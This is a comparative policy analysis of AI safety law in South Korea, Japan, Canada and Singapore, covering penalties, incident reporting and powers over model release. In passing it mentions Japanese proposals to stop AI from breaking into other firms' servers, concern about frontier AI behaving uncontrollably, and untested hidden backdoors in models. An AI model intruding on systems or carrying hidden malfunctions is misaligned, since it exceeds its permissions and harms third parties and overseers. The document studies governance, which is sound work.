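Civil society groups objected to the Act's priorities from the start. APC (2025), in a report on AI in Korea, described it as a law "focusing on industrial development". Critics also say it does little for people harmed by AI. Helen Lee gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Under the Act, xAI would have to label such an image and could be fined up to 30 million won if it did not, but the Act would not protect the person in the photograph. A separate law sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for people who make sexual deepfakes intending to distribute them, but it leaves the tool available.

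The ministry does not claim the Act is complete. Kim Kyeong-man, its deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the law passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". The government says the light penalties are meant to encourage compliance rather than punish. This is a reasonable way to introduce a new law, but it does not address Helen Lee's point that the fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies even after the grace period. By comparison, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million.

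Companies complained that the law was vague and costly. Within a week of the vote in December 2024, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The American trade association CCIA (2025) objected that the term "AI business" was too broad and did not distinguish those who build a system from those who put it into a service. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups a year later, 98 percent said they were not ready to comply.

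BSA gives the example of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, which the draft notice counts towards the 10^26 total. A company that takes a model just under the threshold and trains it past that point would have to meet every duty in Article 32, including assessing the original training, which it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties under the article. Such cases are probably rare, since fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power than the original training, but the rule would put the duties on the company with less information.

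BSA also warns that if every risk that materializes counts as an incident, companies may assess fewer risks so that they have fewer to report. This objection should also concern people who want strict rules, because the ministry depends on what companies tell it.

The ministry responded to the companies mainly with concessions. An official promised "only the minimum necessary regulations" after 74 meetings and work with more than 80 private-sector experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry agreed to recognise compliance with similar duties under other laws and added the grace period and a help desk. The review group it launched in March 2026 includes academics, industry associations and civic groups.

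These measures have not settled who is responsible for what. In November 2026 Kim Dong-won reported criticism from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, that companies still could not tell which duties fell on whom. Kang also said there was too little procedure for deciding who is liable, and for compensating people, when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. South Korea's human rights commission had also warned that the decree's lack of clarity would leave loopholes, while companies fear that vague rules will cover too much.

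### The bills to change the Act

Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of the National Assembly filed nine bills to amend the Act, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills would not all change the Act in the same direction.

| Lead sponsor | Party | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won | People Power | State designation and management of models that endanger national security or public safety |
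| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Advance limits on what an AI agent may do, and controls on its links to other systems |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | High-impact status for AI that assigns or manages workers |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic | An express right to train AI on data that is not personal |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | No label for minor edits such as colour correction |
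| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Separate labelling duties for developers and service providers |

Another of the bills would add children and teenagers to the groups that the Act treats as vulnerable.

Kim Sung-won's bill, filed with nine colleagues on 3 August, comes closest to addressing deployment authority. Its sponsors argue that powerful new models have made threats to national security real, while the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI. This argument overlooks Article 32, but it has some force because the government had found no model to which that article applied. The bill would let the state designate a model as high-risk because of the danger it poses, a change from a threshold based largely on computing power.

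How much power the bill would create depends on what "manage" means, which could be extra reporting, compulsory security measures or a ban on release. Ahn's account includes a system for responding to cyber threats and the protection of critical infrastructure, but no power to forbid or withdraw a model. Designation would be a natural first step towards such a power, since a government has to identify dangerous models before it can stop them.

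On 7 August, seven of the nine bills were with the Assembly's science and broadcasting committee and two were still open for public comment. There is no sign that Kim Sung-won's bill had become law by early December. The amendments that moved forward had other aims. According to Shin & Kim, a set that took effect in July deals with public procurement, start-up funding and help for people who struggle to use AI. Another, which Lee Kyung-tae of Newspim reported as passed in October, requires government-funded projects to share their training data.

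On 6 November the presidential strategy council adopted a framework for how all ministries should legislate on AI, partly because lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year Assembly. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties rather than add to them, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim Dong-won, 2026). Defence and national security, which the Act does not cover, may get a separate law. The government will also legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle.

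Kim Sung-won's bill only partly fits this framework. It amends the existing Act, as the council prefers, but it would probably give some developers new duties. Because it deals with national security, it might also belong in the separate law, although a commercial model that endangers security differs from an AI system built for the armed forces. The clause on urgent dangers gives the bill its best chance, and an actual incident would probably help it more than its sponsors' arguments have so far. The council is also setting up a task force on superintelligence, which is to propose ten additions to the national AI action plan by June 2027.

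Proposals to strengthen the institute itself are more modest. Lee Jeong-heon has called for it to have a separate budget and control over appointments, which would make it more independent but give it no power over companies. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, goes further. It recommends dropping the computing threshold, which it calls a poor guide to risk, and amending Article 12 so that the institute could evaluate systems in high-impact sectors after release, monitor failures and publish its findings.

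The institute already tests models that are on sale, so ITIF's proposal would mainly add a clear mandate to follow incidents and publish results. That might end the practice of letting companies object to publication. But the proposal applies only after release, so it would not give the institute access to models before launch, and developers would still decide whether to keep selling them.

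## The debate over binding powers in Japan, Canada and Singapore

South Korea's science minister can order a developer to correct a breach. Japan's government does not yet have this power, but in November 2026 it outlined a law that would grant it. Canada spent two and a half years on a bill that included a power to halt dangerous systems, but the bill did not become law. Singapore has preferred voluntary frameworks, backed by laws for particular industries.

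### What Japan's present law allows

The AI Promotion Act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office. Its main purpose is to get more people in Japan to develop and use AI. Under Article 16, as described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), the state gathers information about AI and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, so the state can request information and recommend corrections but cannot compel companies to comply.

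The Act is also badly suited to problems that testers find before a release, because its provision for analysing cases is written for those in which someone's rights have already been harmed. A government working group began reviewing the law on 28 October 2026. Its points for discussion included whether the state could require a report before any harm had occurred, and that Japan's industry laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and trial of a model without rules.

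### Plans for a stronger institute

The first proposals were about the institute rather than the law. On 19 December 2025, a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the world's AI developers should commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before announcing or releasing them. The panel did not propose that the state should compel developers to do so. It also wanted every ministry to lend staff to the institute, and called for salaries above the civil service scale.

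On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on the British model. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) reproduced both the proposal and the instruction in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), but set a slower timetable of 60 people within the 2026 financial year and 100 by the 2028 financial year. The government had set aside 8.8 billion yen in a supplementary budget to speed up the work.

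In that April paper, the Cabinet Office called the institute a "public third-party body" that checks AI from a specialist and neutral position, but said it lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop its automatic testing tool, which it published under its own name. It had not checked AI systems for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. As a result, according to the paper, the institute only wrote guides for companies.

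The Cabinet Office proposed that the institute do much more than publish further guides. The institute would give technical help with Article 16 inquiries, for instance into deepfakes or discrimination in hiring. It would test whether new products from companies with which it has agreements, such as Anthropic, could be seriously misused. It would also work with developers to assess products and pass on technical information that could help keep high-risk ones off the market. This last task comes close to authority over deployment, but the institute would only supply the information, and the Cabinet Office did not name anyone with the power to keep a product off the market.

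By July the government had begun to address how ministries would use the institute's findings. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) called for the institute to evaluate frontier AI proactively to deter events that threaten national security. It also called for mechanisms to connect the results to ministries' systems, guidelines and operations, and for a continuing review of the AI Promotion Act. Under the existing Act, a ministry could change its guidelines in response to a bad result, but it still could not issue orders to the developer.

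### The November proposals

The working group had seven members, including law professors, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Its secretariat classified AI by capability and type of risk, and proposed new binding rules only for highly capable AI that poses certain grave risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The outline of 18 November narrowed those risks to AI that could cause serious social disruption, either because someone uses it for cyberattacks or terrorism or because it behaves unexpectedly. As Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reported, the amended law would contain five things:

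- a duty to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer the state's requests for reports
- a state power to make recommendations and give orders about safety measures
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order
- a larger role for the institute

The group called the penalties "indirect". A company would face punishment for defying the state over poor safeguards, but not for the safeguards themselves. One passage of the outline suggested that ignoring a recommendation might be enough to incur a penalty. Later accounts, such as IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news agency Kyodo, describe a recommendation first, then an order if the company ignores it, and a penalty only if the company still refuses.

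The outline did not set a capability threshold. The group's papers noted that the EU and California base theirs on the amount of computation used in training, but at the first meeting someone pointed out that capable models would come to need less computation and that measured abilities should count as well. Counting abilities would give the institute's tests a legal purpose, since somebody would have to do the measuring.

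### Whether companies share more with a body that cannot punish them

One reason the group gave for legislating was that some companies had not cooperated with the state's inquiries under Article 16. This bears on the usual argument for institutes without powers, which is that companies will be more open with them.

This evidence is limited because the outline did not identify the companies or the inquiries, and the companies refused the government rather than the institute's testers. But it does show that companies sometimes refuse a request that carries no penalty, even when it comes from the government of a large economy.

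Britain offers better evidence for the voluntary approach. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, even though its access is voluntary and has come under threat. Developers that grant access get a large, skilled team looking for faults they would rather fix early. Japan's institute has much less to offer them, so goodwill is probably a weaker substitute for legal power there than in Britain.

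Indirect penalties might preserve some of that goodwill, because a company that found and reported a fault would not be fined for it, though its report could lead to an order.

### What the developers wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Their positions did not divide neatly into companies for and against regulation.

Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, including compulsory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Complying would cost less for a company that already prepares such reports for other governments than for a newcomer, but that is not a reason to reject the proposals.

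Google asked Japan's government to avoid rigid rules, especially duties that apply before a developer offers a model to users. If the government required incident reports, Google wanted them limited to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. Under that limit, the government might never hear of a near miss or of a fault that a developer found before launch.

SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, was more worried about fairness. It wanted the state to request only necessary information and to protect trade secrets. It also argued that if the rules did not cover services run from abroad, domestic companies would bear the burden.

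The outline addressed much of this. It promised to protect confidential information, avoid duplicate reports and align Japan's rules with those of other countries. It also proposed that companies that only build someone else's model into their own product should not automatically have the same duties as the original provider.

### The outline of 27 November

On 27 November the government presented an outline of the bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press report, confirms that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks and that operators would have to report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders. IT Home's summary of Kyodo adds that models would have to refuse questions about making biological weapons,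 and that companies would have to stop their AI from breaking into other firms' servers.

The size of the penalties is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Neither Jiji's report nor the summary of Kyodo's report gives an amount or mentions inspections, so these details are best treated as unconfirmed. If the figure is right, the maximum fine would be about 30 times South Korea's, but below the $1 million in California's law and far below the EU's limit for the largest general-purpose models (€15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover).

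Jiji reports that "the government" would have the power to give orders, but does not name a minister or agency. The institute would not give orders. Faisal reports that it would assess models and judge whether their safeguards were adequate, so its opinion would be important even though it would not be a regulator.

| Power | AI Promotion Act now | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | The state can ask, without a penalty for refusal | Compulsory reports, with penalties |
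| Ordering a correction | Guidance and advice only | Recommendations, then orders backed by penalties |
| Stopping a release | No power | No express power in the published accounts |

The orders would concern safety measures, but an order to repair a safeguard might in practice keep a model off the market if the company had to withdraw it to comply. According to IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), another summary of Kyodo's reporting, officials were thinking mainly of companies that refuse to consult the government after a problem occurs.

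The record of the October meeting lists a stronger power, emergency orders in cases involving public safety, among the points for discussion, but the five items in the November outline did not include it. Japan has therefore seriously debated compulsory reports and corrections, but has only begun to debate authority over deployment.

The omission would matter in the pathogen case if the institute's testers found the fault a week before launch. Even if they told the government that day, officials would have to issue a recommendation and wait for the company's response before issuing an order, and the company could launch the model in the meantime. An emergency order could prevent this, but the government would need to say what evidence would justify one and how quickly a company could challenge it.

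### Whether Japan can reach foreign developers

The models that most concern the working group come largely from abroad, so its outline proposed to cover any sufficiently capable service that people in Japan use "to a certain extent", wherever the provider is based. This answers the legal part of the objection that a country without leading developers cannot regulate them, but members of the group themselves asked whether Japan could enforce the rules.

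Japan's ability to enforce binding rules probably depends on the company. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent representatives of their Japanese operations or businesses to the hearing, and they have customers in Japan they would not want to lose. A developer without an office there could ignore a fine more easily. The group also discussed models with published weights whose developer nobody can identify, in which case there may be no company to receive an order.

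A developer could respond to strict rules in Japan by releasing its models there later, or not at all. That threat is more credible against a smaller market, and less so if several countries make the same demands. Anthropic's proposal for a single evaluation and report would save companies money and help governments that have little leverage alone.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

Japan's proposals separate testing from enforcement. This preserves companies' goodwill, and it also means the testers do not have to defend earlier decisions. A body that both approved and tested models might be slow to admit that it had missed something.

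Ministries with enforcement powers could ignore the institute's findings. The July plan acknowledged this risk by calling for links between evaluation results and ministries' rules, but none of the five items in the November outline would oblige the government to respond to a finding. A modest improvement would be to require the government to answer the institute within a fixed time and give reasons if it decided not to act. This would keep the institute out of enforcement while making it harder for a ministry to ignore an unwelcome report. The institute would still need enough independence from the ministries above it to write such a report.

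Jiji reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament. Faisal expects the government to submit it in the ordinary session of 2027. The present Act applies until parliament passes the bill.

### Canada's lapsed bill

The Cabinet Office's April paper grouped Singapore, Canada and South Korea together as countries whose institutes rely on open-source tools and the research community. This describes the institutes fairly, but it is a poor guide to the countries' laws, because South Korea has a binding Act and Canada came close to having a stronger one.

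Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with privacy. The Act would have given a minister all three powers over "high-impact" systems, a category that later regulations were to define. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and required a company to fix the problems the audit found. With reasonable grounds to believe that a system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could also have ordered the company to stop using it or making it available.

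The minister would have had real but narrow authority over deployment. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, and the minister would have had to show that the harm was both serious and imminent. Lawyers could have disputed whether a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen meets that test before anyone has tried to use the answer.

In September 2023, while parliament was still considering the bill, the government published a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI. Companies that signed it promised, among other things, to assess risks and test their systems against attack. The code had no penalties and was meant as a stopgap until the law was in place. But the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, less than two months after the Canadian institute had opened.

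Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, said in June 2025 that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He did not plan to simply bring back the old bill.

The bill would have raised the question of separation more sharply than Japan's proposals do. The industry minister would have been the responsible minister unless the government had designated someone else. That minister's department also promotes the AI industry and now houses the institute, so testers, enforcers and promoters could all have answered to the same person. This would have made it easy to pass on findings but also to set them aside.

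### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a version for generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary, as is AI Verify, a set of testing tools that the government launched in 2022. Lee Wan Sie, now the institute's head for policy, told CNBC in June 2023 that the government wanted to learn how people were using the technology before deciding whether it needed more regulation. She did not rule out introducing rules later.

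Waiting has some merit because the tests are still unreliable, as the joint exercises showed. A law written in 2023 that required a particular test might already look foolish. But duties to report incidents or answer a government's questions don't depend on a perfect test, so the unreliability of tests is a better argument against required test scores than against all binding rules.

Singapore's approach is not entirely voluntary either. A company that sells AI software as a medical device generally has to register it first with the Health Sciences Authority, which can refuse. A 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates also lets officials order people to take the material down. These laws give the state strong powers over particular products and pieces of content, but not over the underlying general-purpose model, which might cause the same fault in many products.

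The argument about market size is stronger for Singapore than for Japan. A leading developer could leave a country of about six million people without losing much revenue. But many technology companies run their Asian business from Singapore, and the government could ask them for reports they already prepare for larger markets. A unilateral ban on a model would be much harder to sustain, especially if people in Singapore could still use the model through a foreign service.
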